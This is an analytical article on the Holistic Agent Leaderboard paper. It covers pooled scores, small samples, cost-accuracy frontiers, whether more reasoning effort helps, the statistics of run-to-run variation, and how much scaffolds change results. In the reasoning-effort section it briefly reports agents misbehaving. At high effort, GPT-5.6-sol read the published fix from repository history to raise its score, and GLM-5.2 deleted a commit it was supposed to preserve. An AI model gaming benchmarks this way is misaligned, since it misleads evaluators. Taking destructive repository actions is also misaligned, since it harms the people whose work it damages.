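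Part of this gap arises because the pooled figure counts a task as solved if any agent solves it. Suppose 23 agents each have an independent 10% chance of solving each task. Each would score about 10%, yet at least one would succeed on about 91% of the tasks. Every additional attempt can raise the pooled figure, even if it is a lucky guess. A user could not reach 96.4% on GAIA just by running all 23 agents, because the user would still have to pick the right answer to each task without an answer key.

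On SciCode, by contrast, the agents kept solving the same few problems. If the 21 runs had kept the same scores but succeeded independently of one another, together they would have solved nearly 60% of the problems. They solved 11 of 65 (17%). None of the models tested solved the other 54 with either scaffold, which is better evidence that SciCode is hard than the low top score alone.

The pooled figure is also not an upper limit for later agents. On CORE-Bench Hard, it is 77.8%, or 35 of 45 papers. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code later matched that total in automatic grading, and Princeton University has since declared the benchmark solved.

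### Public answers and small samples

For GAIA and AssistantBench, HAL used public questions instead of the private sets behind the official leaderboards. This made the evaluations easier to run because the harness could score answers immediately, but public answers can end up in a model's training data or an agent's search results. GAIA's developers ask people not to repost the public questions or train on them, but have no obvious way to enforce this. A high score on these questions is therefore weaker evidence of ability than the same score on a private set.

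Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the limitation, though their stated concern is that the private sets may contain a different mix of tasks. They planned to work with the benchmarks' developers on secure portals for submitting agents to the private tests.

HAL also used only 33 of AssistantBench's 214 tasks, 165 of GAIA's 450 and 50 of SWE-bench Verified's 500. Using the smaller set for SWE-bench Verified saved a great deal of money, but it made each task worth two percentage points, and four configurations tied for first place in the paper at 54%. Princeton University's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* page later listed two runs of Opus 4.1 in the same scaffold that differed by 14 points.

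Princeton calls the 50 tasks a random subset. But according to *SWE-bench_Verified_mini*, a documentation page for EvalScope, another evaluation framework, the selection preserved the full set's distribution of difficulty and test pass rates. If so, the average score on these tasks should be closer to the full benchmark's than a random subset's would be, although 50 tasks would still be few for telling similar models apart.

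Kapoor and colleagues say the smaller set gives a "focused but limited view" of software engineering and promise to move to complete versions in later releases. They make a similar promise about TAU-bench, whose successor, τ²-Bench, fixes several of the known problems. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the original TAU-bench airline tasks, 24 of the 50 have faults in their grading or specification. The university's *Benchmark* page for the 26 remaining tasks explains that some answer keys require the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy says it must not cancel, and that other tasks involve dates that have already passed.

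Agents can pass some faulty tasks. The best airline agent in the paper passed 28 tasks, although at most 26 of the airline tasks were sound. But an agent can also lose points on faulty tasks for following the rules, so the original scores are poor evidence of how well agents handle customer service.

A study summarised in AI Responsibly's *Major Theme at ICLR 2026* found that comparing language models reliably may take around 250 examples. Of the leaderboard's benchmarks, only Online Mind2Web and USACO are that large. The study used question-and-answer tests, so the threshold may differ for agents, whose longer tasks leave more room for chance events.

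## How accuracy is compared with cost

HAL plots each agent's accuracy against the cost of a whole run. It includes cost because *AI Agents That Matter* showed that simple baseline agents could outperform many complex ones on HumanEval and cost much less to run.

### From tokens to dollars

Model providers charge one price for input tokens, which the model reads, and a higher one, in most cases, for output tokens, which it writes. HAL adds up both charges over every model call in a run:

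cost = sum over all calls of (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

This is a standard method. Weights & Biases, which makes HAL's logging tool Weave, documents the same formula, and Hazy Research's *Cost Tracking* gives it for an unrelated tool.

On USACO's 307 programming problems, GPT-5 wrote 5.19 million output tokens, which cost $51.90 at $10 per million. The remaining $12.23 of the run's $64.13 total paid for about 9.8 million input tokens at $1.25 per million. Agents read far more than they write because each new call usually resends the earlier steps to the model.

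Kapoor and colleagues explain that the harness has a price table and will not start a run with a model not listed in it. If an evaluator resumes an interrupted run, the harness deletes outdated records to avoid counting the same calls twice.

### Drawing the frontier

A buyer who cares only about cost and accuracy has no reason to choose an agent if another is both cheaper and more accurate. The agents left after ruling these out form the simplest Pareto frontier. HAL uses a stricter version, the upper convex hull, which has the shape of a string pulled tight over the top of the points on a chart of accuracy against cost.

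Kapoor and colleagues draw straight lines between agents because a user can split tasks between them. Someone who sends a random 30% of tasks to agent A and the rest to agent B will, on average, get a cost and an accuracy on the line between the two. The frontier starts at zero cost and zero accuracy because a user can also deploy no agent.

Four agents form the frontier on USACO, all in the same scaffold. "High" and "Low" after a model's name refer to its reasoning effort.

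| Model | Problems solved | Accuracy | Cost of run | Extra cost per extra problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83 | 27.0% | $1.46 | $0.018 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 120 | 39.1% | $12.08 | $0.287 |
| o4-mini High | 178 | 58.0% | $44.04 | $0.551 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 69.7% | $64.13 | $0.558 |

The last column compares each agent with the one above it, except for Gemini, in the top row, which is compared with using no agent. DeepSeek V3, for example, solved 37 more problems than Gemini for an extra $10.62, or about 29 cents per additional problem. This cost always rises from one agent to the next along a convex hull.

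GPT-4.1 solved 138 problems (45.0%) for $28.10. Every cheaper agent was less accurate, and every more accurate agent cost more. GPT-4.1 is still below the frontier, because a user could get better results by sending half the problems to DeepSeek V3 and half to o4-mini High. This would cost almost the same on average ($28.06), but the expected accuracy would be about 48.5%, or 149 problems.

o4-mini High only just qualifies. A mixture of DeepSeek V3 and GPT-5 at the same cost would reach 57.9%, which is 0.09 percentage points lower. One problem is worth 0.33 points, so o4-mini High would have dropped off the frontier if it had solved one problem fewer.

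Including the origin also means the cheapest agent does not automatically qualify. On AssistantBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash was the cheapest at $2.18 but scored only 2.6%, while o4-mini Low scored 28.1% for $9.22. A user could run o4-mini Low on just under a quarter of the tasks, skip the rest, and expect to score 6.6% for the same $2.18.

### Would a real user mix agents?

Mixing makes sense for someone with a fixed budget and a large batch of similar tasks. With $28 to spend on the USACO problems, the half-and-half mixture should solve about 11 more than GPT-4.1. With only one task, the user would have an even chance of getting the weaker or the stronger agent. A company would also have to maintain two agents, and its customers would get better or worse service at random.

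Without a fixed budget, a user who values every correct answer equally never needs a mixture and can choose a single model using the last column of the table. If a solved problem is worth 40 cents, DeepSeek V3 is best, because each extra problem that o4-mini High solves costs 55 cents. If a solved problem is worth a dollar, GPT-5 is best. o4-mini High is best only if a solved problem is worth between 55.1 and 55.8 cents, and GPT-4.1 is never the best choice.

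Users can often do better than random mixing by choosing which tasks go to the more expensive agent. Suppose a user runs DeepSeek V3 on all 307 USACO problems, then runs o4-mini High on the 187 that V3 failed. If o4-mini High costs its average of 14 cents per problem, the two runs would cost about $39 in total. Together, the agents should solve at least the 178 problems that o4-mini High solved on its own, while a random mixture at the same cost would solve about 169. This approach requires a reliable way to spot wrong answers, and the failed problems may well cost more than average. Where it works, HAL's frontier understates the accuracy a user can get from the same agents at a given cost.

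### What the frontiers showed

Kapoor and colleagues report that, on average, fewer than a third of the models tested were on the frontier for each benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier for seven of the nine benchmarks, GPT-5 and o4-mini Low were each on it for four, and DeepSeek R1 was not on it for any.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard paper also reports that the most expensive model was on the frontier of only one benchmark. This holds for Claude Opus 4.1 without extra reasoning, which had the highest price per token. It had the highest accuracy on CORE-Bench Hard, scoring 51.1% at a cost of $412.42. On every benchmark in the main analysis, the run with the highest total cost was off the frontier. On CORE-Bench Hard, that run was Opus 4.1 High, which cost almost $100 more than Opus 4.1 without extra reasoning and scored nine percentage points lower.

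On the SciCode leaderboard, Opus 4.1 with tools scored 7.7% at a cost of $625.13, while o4-mini Low scored 9.2% for $1.74. The o4-mini Low run answered the prompt directly, using a scaffold that was not part of the main analysis.

One of the paper's examples doesn't match its results table. The paper reports that o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30% on ScienceAgentBench and that o4-mini was about five times cheaper. In the table, o4-mini Low scored 27.4% for $3.95 and GPT-5 scored 30.4% for $18.26. The price gap is about right, but GPT-5 solved three more of the 102 tasks. A better example would have been o3, which scored higher than GPT-5 for less money (33.3% for $11.69).

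The number of times each model appears on the frontier also depends on how one treats scaffolds. The published counts can be reproduced from the leaderboards only by averaging each model's accuracy and cost over the scaffolds it ran in. The averaging affects three of the nine benchmarks, since the other six used only one scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, o4-mini Low scored 54% for $259 in one scaffold and 6% for $87 in the other. The average, 30% for $173, falls below the frontier, although the first agent matched the benchmark's best score at a lower cost than any other agent with that score.

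Treating each scaffold as a separate agent raises o4-mini Low's count of frontier places from four to five. GPT-5's count also rises from four to five, by a margin of 0.03 percentage points on CORE-Bench Hard. Opus 4.1 High loses its only place, and Gemini keeps its seven. The broad finding doesn't change, but comparing separate agents is more useful to a buyer, who can avoid the worse scaffold.

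### Distance from the frontier

An agent just below the frontier may still be a reasonable choice, so Kapoor and colleagues also measure each model's distance from the frontier. They take the logarithm of each cost, so that a rise from $2 to $4 counts as much as one from $200 to $400. They then rescale the values to a common range and find the distance from each model to the nearest point on the frontier, which is zero for models on the frontier.

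Gemini 2.0 Flash has the best average distance, at 0.003, followed by o4-mini Low at 0.022. GPT-5 averages 0.058. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.1 High are last, at 0.262 and 0.276.

A model can rank well on this measure without being useful. The frontier starts with an agent that does nothing and costs nothing, so any agent that does very little for very little money is close to it. On AssistantBench, Gemini has a distance of 0.015 with an accuracy of 2.6%, while GPT-5 has a distance of 0.171 with an accuracy of 35.2%, the second highest on the benchmark. GPT-5 is farther from the frontier because o3 was more accurate, at 38.8%, for little more than a third of the cost.

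A buyer with a fixed budget would care more about the accuracy lost at that budget. By that standard, Gemini and GPT-5 are almost equal, at 4.0 and 3.6 points below the frontier at their respective costs. Gemini's best scores in the main analysis average less than 17% across the nine benchmarks, so its low distance from the frontier doesn't help someone who needs most tasks done correctly.

### Dollars and tokens

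HAL also draws a frontier using the number of tokens instead of dollars. Opus 4.1 is on this frontier for three of the eight benchmarks it attempted, compared with one on the dollar frontier. It often needed relatively few tokens, but they were expensive.

On USACO, token use and dollar cost ranked the models differently. Opus 4.1 without extra reasoning used about 13.5 million tokens in total and GPT-5 about 15 million, as estimated from the prices. But Opus cost $276.19, more than four times as much as GPT-5. At GPT-5's prices, Opus's tokens would have cost about $28. Gemini used about 11.4 million tokens, more than DeepSeek V3's 9.7 million, and solved fewer problems. It is on the dollar frontier only because its price is very low.

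Cost in dollars measures what a buyer pays, but prices can change quickly. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of o3 had fallen by 80% since its release. Price cuts don't affect token counts, so token counts are better for comparing results over time. They are still an imperfect measure of efficiency, because companies divide text into tokens differently and larger models generally need more computing power per token.

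Token use and dollar cost still rank recent models differently. On 29 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 100% on Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a leaderboard of problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics. Gemini used 8.22 million tokens per test and GPT-6 Astra about 960,000, but Gemini cost less, at $5.31 against $6.50.

On six of HAL's nine benchmarks, agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that more accurate agents have usually not been more efficient in their use of tokens. But the correlation is across different models, so it does not show that a given model would do better with more tokens. DeepSeek R1 produced the most output tokens of any model on USACO, 8.52 million, and solved only 38.1% of the problems.

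### Why the website shows different figures

HAL's website has shown different costs from the paper for the same USACO results. In March 2026, the site's scaffold page, *USACO Episodic + Semantic*, listed DeepSeek V3 at $2.78, compared with $12.08 in the paper, and DeepSeek R1 at $8.18, compared with $80.04. The accuracies were the same in both.

The paper and the site probably use different token prices. The paper's prices are $1.25 per million tokens for V3, and $3 for input and $7 for output for R1. Repricing the token counts implied by the paper's costs at 20 cents per million for input and 80 cents for output gives $2.78 for V3 and $8.18 for R1, exactly as on the site.

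The new prices change the frontier even though the agents' behavior is unchanged. Because V3 is so cheap, a mixture of V3 and GPT-5 reaches 59.7% for the same cost as o4-mini High, which scored 58.0%. o4-mini High therefore drops off the frontier, and the site lists only Gemini, V3 and GPT-5 as optimal. Readers can test other prices with a tool on the site's *USACO* benchmark page.

In November 2026 the Princeton University home page listed GPT-5 at 69.1% for $116.63, o4-mini High at 64.8% for $77.28 and o4-mini Low at 53.1% for $24.60. In the paper, o4-mini Low scored only 30.9%, for $21.14. A price change would not affect accuracy, so the home page's figures probably come from other runs, but the page does not explain them. They would put o4-mini Low on the frontier if the other entries stayed the same.

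An agent can also lose its place on the frontier when new results are added to the comparison. *GPT-5 Medium (August 2025)*, the site's page for that model, lists three frontier places, one fewer than the paper. The missing one is GAIA, where GPT-5 scored 62.8% for $359.83. The site includes the generalist scaffold's GAIA runs, and in one of these Claude 3.7 Sonnet High scored 64.2% for $122.49.

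### What the cost figures leave out

Providers often charge less for input they have recently processed and cached. HAL's accounting can apply these discounts, but Kapoor and colleagues say it did not yet do so for SWE-Agent, the task-specific scaffold for SWE-bench Verified Mini. The reported costs for SWE-Agent are therefore too high.

The error could be large. Opus 4.1 without extra reasoning cost $1,789.67 in SWE-Agent, of which only about $55 was for its 0.73 million output tokens. The other 97% was for input. If nine tenths of that input had come from the cache at a tenth of the normal price, the bill would have been about $384.

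The same discount could affect the frontier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet High and o4-mini Low both scored 54%, and at full prices they cost $388.88 and $259.20. Under the same assumption, o4-mini Low would cost about $75 and Sonnet between $74 and $81, so either could be cheaper. The real discounts and the share of cached input vary between companies, so we would need the logs to determine which was cheaper.

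The formula also counts only tokens, leaving out virtual machine rental, any web search fees, and the time people spend checking the agent's work. GPT-5 cost about 21 cents per USACO problem. If a programmer earns $30 an hour, a minute of checking costs 50 cents, so a more accurate agent may be cheaper overall even if its tokens cost several times as much.

HAL's comparison also leaves out speed, because its parallel runs distort the timings. Some users care more about speed than about saving a few cents. Vals AI lists the duration of each test alongside its cost. GPT-6 Astra took almost 32 minutes per test, Gemini 4 Argon about 24, and Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 95.06%, about 17.

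The most serious omission is the harm from mistakes, since wrong answers count the same as no answer on HAL's frontier. If each correct USACO answer earned a user $1 and each wrong one cost $1, the user would gain about $57 with GPT-5 and $5 with o4-mini High after paying for tokens. The user would lose $79 with DeepSeek V3 and $142 with Gemini, the other two agents on the frontier.

Other leaderboards have since adopted the same kind of chart. Exgentic's *Open Agent Leaderboard* plots accuracy against cost for agents that have not been tuned to a particular field. Arena, which runs public rankings of AI models, added costs and a Pareto frontier to its Agent Arena in 2026 after analysing more than 1.7 million user sessions. Agent Arena's costs come from tasks that people gave to agents, and these tasks may be much shorter or longer than those in a fixed benchmark.

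## Whether more reasoning helped, and what single runs can show

A buyer who wants higher accuracy can switch to a more expensive model or pay for more reasoning from the same one. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act, and providers bill for this text as output. Kapoor and colleagues tested whether a higher reasoning-effort setting made agents more accurate.

### Thirty-six pairs of runs

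Each comparison is between two runs that use the same model, scaffold and benchmark and differ only in reasoning effort. The Claude models ran once without reasoning and once at "high". OpenAI's o4-mini, which always reasons, ran at "low" and at "high". Claude Sonnet 4 appears only on Online Mind2Web, where it replaced Opus 4.1. The counts in the table below are recalculated from the accuracies in the paper's leaderboards.

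| Model | Settings compared | Pairs | Accuracy fell | Equal | Accuracy rose | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | None, high | 10 | 6 | 1 | 3 | −2.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None, high | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 | −0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None, high | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | Low, high | 12 | 4 | 2 | 6 | +4.1 |
| All | | 36 | 17 | 4 | 15 | +0.4 |

Kapoor and colleagues report in the body of the paper that higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of the 36 pairs. The recount gives the same total, with 17 falls and four ties. But they write in the abstract that higher effort reduced accuracy "in the majority of runs", when it did so in only 17 of 36 pairs, or 47%. The falls are a majority only if one leaves out the ties, and chance alone would often produce the resulting split of 17 to 15.

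The same wording appears in the October 2025 preprint by Kapoor and colleagues. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) repeated it in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* when describing earlier work on reasoning effort.

A count of rises and falls also doesn't reflect their size. On SciCode, Opus 4.1 fell from 7.7% to 6.9%, a loss of half a problem out of 65. (An agent can't solve half a problem in a single run, so 6.9% is probably an average of two runs.) On USACO, o4-mini rose from 30.9% to 58.0%, a gain of 83 problems, but each of these changes counts as one pair. Eleven of the 17 falls were worth two tasks or fewer, compared with four of the 15 rises.

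The average change was a rise of 0.4 points, but without o4-mini's result on USACO it was a fall of 0.3 points. Both averages are close to zero, although some individual changes were very large.

### How much of a change could be chance

An accuracy score is an estimate based on a limited number of tasks. Suppose an agent would solve half of all possible airline requests. On a benchmark of 50 such requests, it might solve 25, but 22 or 29 would be unremarkable. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For an accuracy *p* on *n* tasks, it is

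standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* at 50% and *n* at 50, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the score, so a score of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy from 36% to 64%.

A difference between two scores is less certain than either score, because both can be off. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For two runs at about 50% on 50 tasks, that is 10 points, so the gap has to reach about 20 points before it can be distinguished from chance. Lowering that threshold to five points would take nearly 800 tasks, and HAL's largest benchmark, USACO, has 307.

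The five largest changes in HAL's experiment look like this when one treats the runs as independent:

| Benchmark | Scaffold | Model | Lower effort | Higher effort | Change (points) | Standard error | Change ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | Episodic + Semantic | o4-mini | 30.9% | 58.0% | +27.0 | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Generalist | Opus 4.1 | 54.0% | 32.0% | −22.0 | 9.7 | 2.3 |
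| CORE-Bench Hard | Generalist | o4-mini | 15.6% | 35.6% | +20.0 | 9.0 | 2.2 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Generalist | 3.7 Sonnet | 56.0% | 44.0% | −12.0 | 9.9 | 1.2 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | CORE-Agent | 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 24.4% | −11.1 | 9.6 | 1.2 |

Only the top three pairs pass the usual threshold of about two standard errors, and no other pair exceeds 1.5. Two of the three are rises. Even these three need some caution, because if reasoning effort never made any difference, about one comparison in 20 would still pass this threshold by chance, or nearly two of the 36. A stricter threshold that allows for the number of comparisons leaves only o4-mini's gain on USACO.

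### What changes when both runs use the same tasks

HAL's paired runs are not independent, because both agents attempted the same tasks. An unusually easy set of tasks would raise both scores and leave the difference between them much the same. The calculation can therefore concentrate on the tasks whose result changed. If higher effort gained *g* tasks and lost *l* tasks out of *n*, then

change = (*g* − *l*) / *n*

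standard error = √(*g* + *l* − (*g* − *l*)² / *n*) / *n*

In an example from Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 at high effort and 73 at the next level up. With the extra effort, it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed. Its score fell by 3.4 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is 4.0 points when the runs are compared task by task and 5.5 when the pairing is ignored, so the fall is well within chance either way.

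This test has an exact version for small numbers of tasks. If effort makes no difference, a task whose result changed is as likely to have been gained as lost. If five results changed, all five would go in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time, which is just above the usual 5% threshold. A net change of fewer than six tasks can therefore never be statistically significant at that threshold. Only nine of HAL's 33 pairs with pass-or-fail scores had a net change of six tasks or more. The 33 pairs exclude AssistantBench, which gives partial credit.

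The paper does not report how many tasks each model gained and lost when reasoning was turned on. These counts matter for the largest fall, where Opus 4.1 passed 27 airline tasks without reasoning and 16 with it. If it lost 11 tasks and gained none, chance would produce a result this lopsided about once in a thousand times. If the two runs passed entirely different tasks, chance would do so about once in eight times. The actual probability is between these two figures, and anyone could calculate it from the public logs. Nearly half of these tasks also have faulty grading or specifications, so even a real fall may not mean worse customer service. The gain for o4-mini on USACO is far too large to put down to chance, whatever the counts are.

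### How much scores vary when nothing changes

Using the same tasks removes one source of variation, but an agent's result on a task can still change from one attempt to the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models in two scaffolds, each at two settings for randomness, and ran every combination ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

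Some of these runs used a temperature of zero, at which the model always chooses the most likely next token. The results still varied, because rounding and the way servers group requests can change which token is most likely. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two attempts at a task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. A small early difference, such as opening a different file first, then led to a different strategy.

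In their figures, one agent averaged 63.5% over ten runs on 500 tasks. The formula above gives a standard error of 2.2 points for that score, but the ten scores had a standard deviation of only 1.1 points because the tasks were the same every time. On 50 tasks, the equivalent standard deviation would be about 3.5 points for one run and 5 for the difference between two. None of HAL's six pairs on SWE-bench Verified Mini changed by more than 4 points, so all six changes could easily be ordinary variation between runs. The variation in HAL may be larger still, since two runs of Opus 4.1 in the same scaffold differ by 14 points on the leaderboard site.

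Results on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in its first run and 0.10 in its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Qwen would rank far ahead based on the first run alone, but behind Gemini based on the third.

The HAL team relied mostly on single runs because of cost. This is a good reason on GAIA, where each Opus 4.1 run cost over $1,300, but a weaker one on ScienceAgentBench, where the average run cost $13. When a configuration has more than one run, HAL's leaderboards show the best one, which could bias a comparison if one effort level had more runs than the other.

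Ten more runs would show whether reasoning really hurt Opus 4.1 on these 50 airline tasks. Finding out whether it would also hurt on other requests would take more tasks.

### What "high" meant

The 4,096-token budget for Anthropic's models was LiteLLM's default for "high", and the models could use less. Because OpenAI does not disclose its budgets, Kapoor and colleagues could not ensure that agents from different companies used equivalent amounts of computing.

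The paper's charts of output tokens show that the same effort label could mean very different amounts of output in different models. On USACO, o4-mini at high effort wrote about 24,000 tokens per problem, while Opus 4.1 at high effort wrote about 3,900. GPT-5 at medium effort wrote about 17,000. These totals include answers and tool calls, so they are only a rough measure of how much each model reasoned.

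The charts also suggest that some pairs may not have tested more reasoning at all. They give output for both runs in 31 of the 36 pairs, and in five of these the higher setting produced less text. On AssistantBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 550,000 tokens without reasoning and 160,000 at high effort. For Opus 4.1, output changed by less than 20% in six of the eight pairs with output figures. On ScienceAgentBench, its output rose from 360,000 to 370,000 tokens, or about 100 tokens per task, and the runs cost $33.37 and $33.75. Either Opus barely used its reasoning budget there or the setting did not take effect.

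With o4-mini, the higher reasoning setting at least tripled output in ten of the 12 pairs. Accuracy rose in six of these ten, stayed the same in two and fell in two. It also fell in the two pairs where output didn't increase, on TAU-bench Airline and with SWE-Agent on SWE-bench Verified Mini. There are few pairs, and the longer output may not come only from extra reasoning, because an agent that takes more steps also writes more. Still, the pairs that most clearly involved extra reasoning provide the weakest evidence that it hurts accuracy.

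### Why more reasoning might hurt

Chance and a reasoning setting that had little effect could explain most of the falls in accuracy, but extra reasoning can also change how an agent works. On the airline tasks, Opus 4.1 wrote slightly more at high effort, yet its cost fell from $180 to $140. At the listed prices, this means it read about 3 million fewer tokens. Since agents reread earlier steps at each new call, it probably took fewer steps. It may have relied on reasoning when it should have checked the booking system or asked the customer, but confirming this would require the logs.

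The higher reasoning setting cost less in 14 of the 36 pairs. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every effort level, it averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off. Turning reasoning off can therefore make an agent make more model calls, so HAL's Claude pairs, which compare no reasoning with high, test something different from its o4-mini pairs, which compare low with high.

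The newer models benefited from more reasoning effort more often than HAL's did. Sun and colleagues tested eight models on Terminal-Bench and on 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, after removing access to the published fixes. From the lowest to the highest setting with reasoning turned on, accuracy rose in 11 of the 16 comparisons, stayed the same in two and fell in three. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 57.3% to 75.3% on Terminal-Bench, but it also scored 75.3% with reasoning turned off, so the size of the benefit depended on which setting was the baseline.

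These agent results also come from single runs. Sun and colleagues emphasize that models often failed tasks they had solved at lower effort, but when they repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals were about as common as chance would predict. They have stronger evidence that effort changes an agent's behaviour. On the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, where the project's history could reveal the official fix, GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at its highest tested effort. Its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, it scored 59.1% at both effort levels. Extra reasoning can therefore raise a score by leading the agent to search harder for an existing answer.

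Higher effort also led agents to check their work more, with mixed results. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort, the average number of checks rose from 6.6 to 12.3 without changing the outcome. GLM-5.2 passed a repository cleanup task at lower effort. At maximum effort, it checked its work more, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit that it was supposed to preserve.

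More reasoning also takes time, which can hurt an agent when its environment keeps changing while it thinks. *LOLPlay* (2026) tested agents on 36 tasks in the video game League of Legends, which runs in real time. No model completed more tasks at high effort than at low. For GPT-6 Astra, response time more than doubled and task success fell by a third. The experiment did not isolate delay as the cause, and another model's response time was longest at medium effort. Most of HAL's tasks do not change while the agent reasons, so this explanation applies less to them.

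*Reveree* (2026), a study of agents that work out what compiled software does, found that the effect of more reasoning effort differed by model. Claude Opus's score fell from 0.517 at low effort to 0.483 at high and 0.448 at extra-high. GPT-5 did worse at medium effort than at its baseline setting, then improved from 0.364 to 0.436 at the highest setting. The steady decline for Opus is weak evidence, because the scores match 15, 14 and 13 successes out of 29, which would mean that each step down was a single challenge.

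Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest reasoning effort and retrying at the highest only after a failure. Compared with always using the highest effort, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. A second attempt at any effort level would produce some of that gain. The method also needs a reliable way to tell that the first attempt failed, which the benchmark provides but many real users lack.

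## How much the scaffold changes the result

Running the same model with a different scaffold moved some of HAL's scores by more than forty points, whereas changing the reasoning setting usually moved scores by a few points.

### What a scaffold does in a run

In a SWE-bench task, the agent has to fix a bug in a software project. The scaffold carries out the model's actions on the project's files and returns the results. It also determines how much of a long output the model sees, how many steps the model can take and what counts as its final answer. A poor choice in any of these can make the agent fail a task the model could have solved.

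SWE-Agent's developers built it for this kind of work. It gives the model a custom shell with commands for editing code in a repository.

HAL's generalist scaffold also has to handle airline bookings and web research. Kapoor and colleagues built it on smolagents, an open-source library from Hugging Face. The model makes a new plan every four steps and can take at most 200 steps per task. The scaffold provides search, browsing and coding tools, a text inspector, and a second model that answers questions about images. For each benchmark, the team added only what the agent needed to take part, such as the answer format or code to set up the environment.

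### Specialised and general scaffolds

In the main analysis, the task-specific scaffold was more accurate than the generalist scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. The generalist scaffold was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that generalist scaffolds sacrifice substantial accuracy to work across benchmarks. They write that the comparison covers three benchmarks, but only these two had usable results from both kinds of scaffold, because the team had discarded the task-specific scaffold for TAU-bench.

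The paper's appendix includes runs of the generalist scaffold that the main analysis left out. The table below adds those on ScienceAgentBench, GAIA and USACO to the main analysis's 24 comparisons. Each combination of model and reasoning setting counts as one configuration.

| Benchmark | Task-specific scaffold | Configurations run in both | Task-specific more accurate | Average lead of task-specific (points) | Generalist cheaper |
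|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | SWE-Agent | 12 | 11 | +27 | 8 |
| ScienceAgentBench | SAB Self-Debug | 7 | 7 | +13 | 0 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | CORE-Agent | 12 | 9 | +4 | 12 |
| GAIA | Open Deep Research | 9 | 3 | −6 | 8 |
| USACO | Episodic + Semantic | 1 | 1 | +20 | 0 |

The large gap on SWE-bench comes mostly from OpenAI's models. Their five configurations averaged 48% in SWE-Agent and about 4% in the generalist scaffold, while the four Claude configurations fell only from 53% to about 35%. OpenAI's o3 solved 23 of the 50 tasks (46%) in SWE-Agent and none in the generalist scaffold, where its run cost $586, more than any other generalist run on the benchmark. Yet OpenAI's models worked well in the generalist scaffold on GAIA, where o4-mini Low scored 58.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 49.7%. The paper does not explain the near-zero scores on SWE-bench, but given the GAIA results,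 they look more like a fault in how these models and the scaffold worked together on that benchmark than a general drawback of using a versatile scaffold.

Some of the generalist's savings come from solving fewer tasks. On SWE-bench, o4-mini High solved one task for $32 in the generalist scaffold and 25 tasks for $248, or about $10 each, in SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent cost less per solved task for seven of the 12 configurations, even though its listed costs don't include caching discounts. On ScienceAgentBench, the generalist cost between 2.7 and 27 times as much as the specialised scaffold and was less accurate every time.

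On CORE-Bench Hard, CORE-Agent's average lead of four points equals about two papers out of 45, and several of the individual gaps are small enough to be chance. One of its three losses is also doubtful. The paper's chart shows DeepSeek R1 scoring higher with the generalist scaffold, but in the results table the January release scored 6.7% with CORE-Agent and 2.2% with the generalist. Using that release for both scaffolds would put CORE-Agent ahead in 10 of 12 comparisons instead of nine.

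GAIA is the main evidence against the paper's conclusion. The generalist scaffold was more accurate for six of the nine configurations, and it lost two of the other three by only one or two questions out of 165. In the third, Claude Opus 4 scored 27 points lower with the generalist scaffold. Later runs on Kapoor and colleagues' site strengthened the case for the generalist scaffold, which holds the top three places on GAIA. Opus 4.1 High scored 68.5% with it for $562, compared with 25.4% for $1,474 with Open Deep Research.

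Excluding incomplete comparisons from the main analysis did not favour one side, because it removed ScienceAgentBench, which would have supported the paper's conclusion, as well as GAIA. But the conclusion is too broad. Specialised scaffolds did better on HAL's coding and data-analysis benchmarks, while the generalist scaffold did better on GAIA, where questions call for a mixture of searching, reading files and calculating. The generalist has tools for all of these, and Open Deep Research, the scaffold it was compared with on GAIA, is a fairly broad research agent.

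Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes MacAgentBench, a later benchmark of 676 tasks in 25 Mac applications. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% of them in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, and 39.2% with only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. OpenClaw includes a library of prewritten recipes for common chores. On tasks that matched a recipe, it reached 89.4% with Claude, compared with 55.9% for a plain screenshot agent. On tasks without one, OpenClaw lost its advantage, and most models did worse in it than in the plain set-up. Much of the benefit therefore came from prewritten knowledge of particular tasks.

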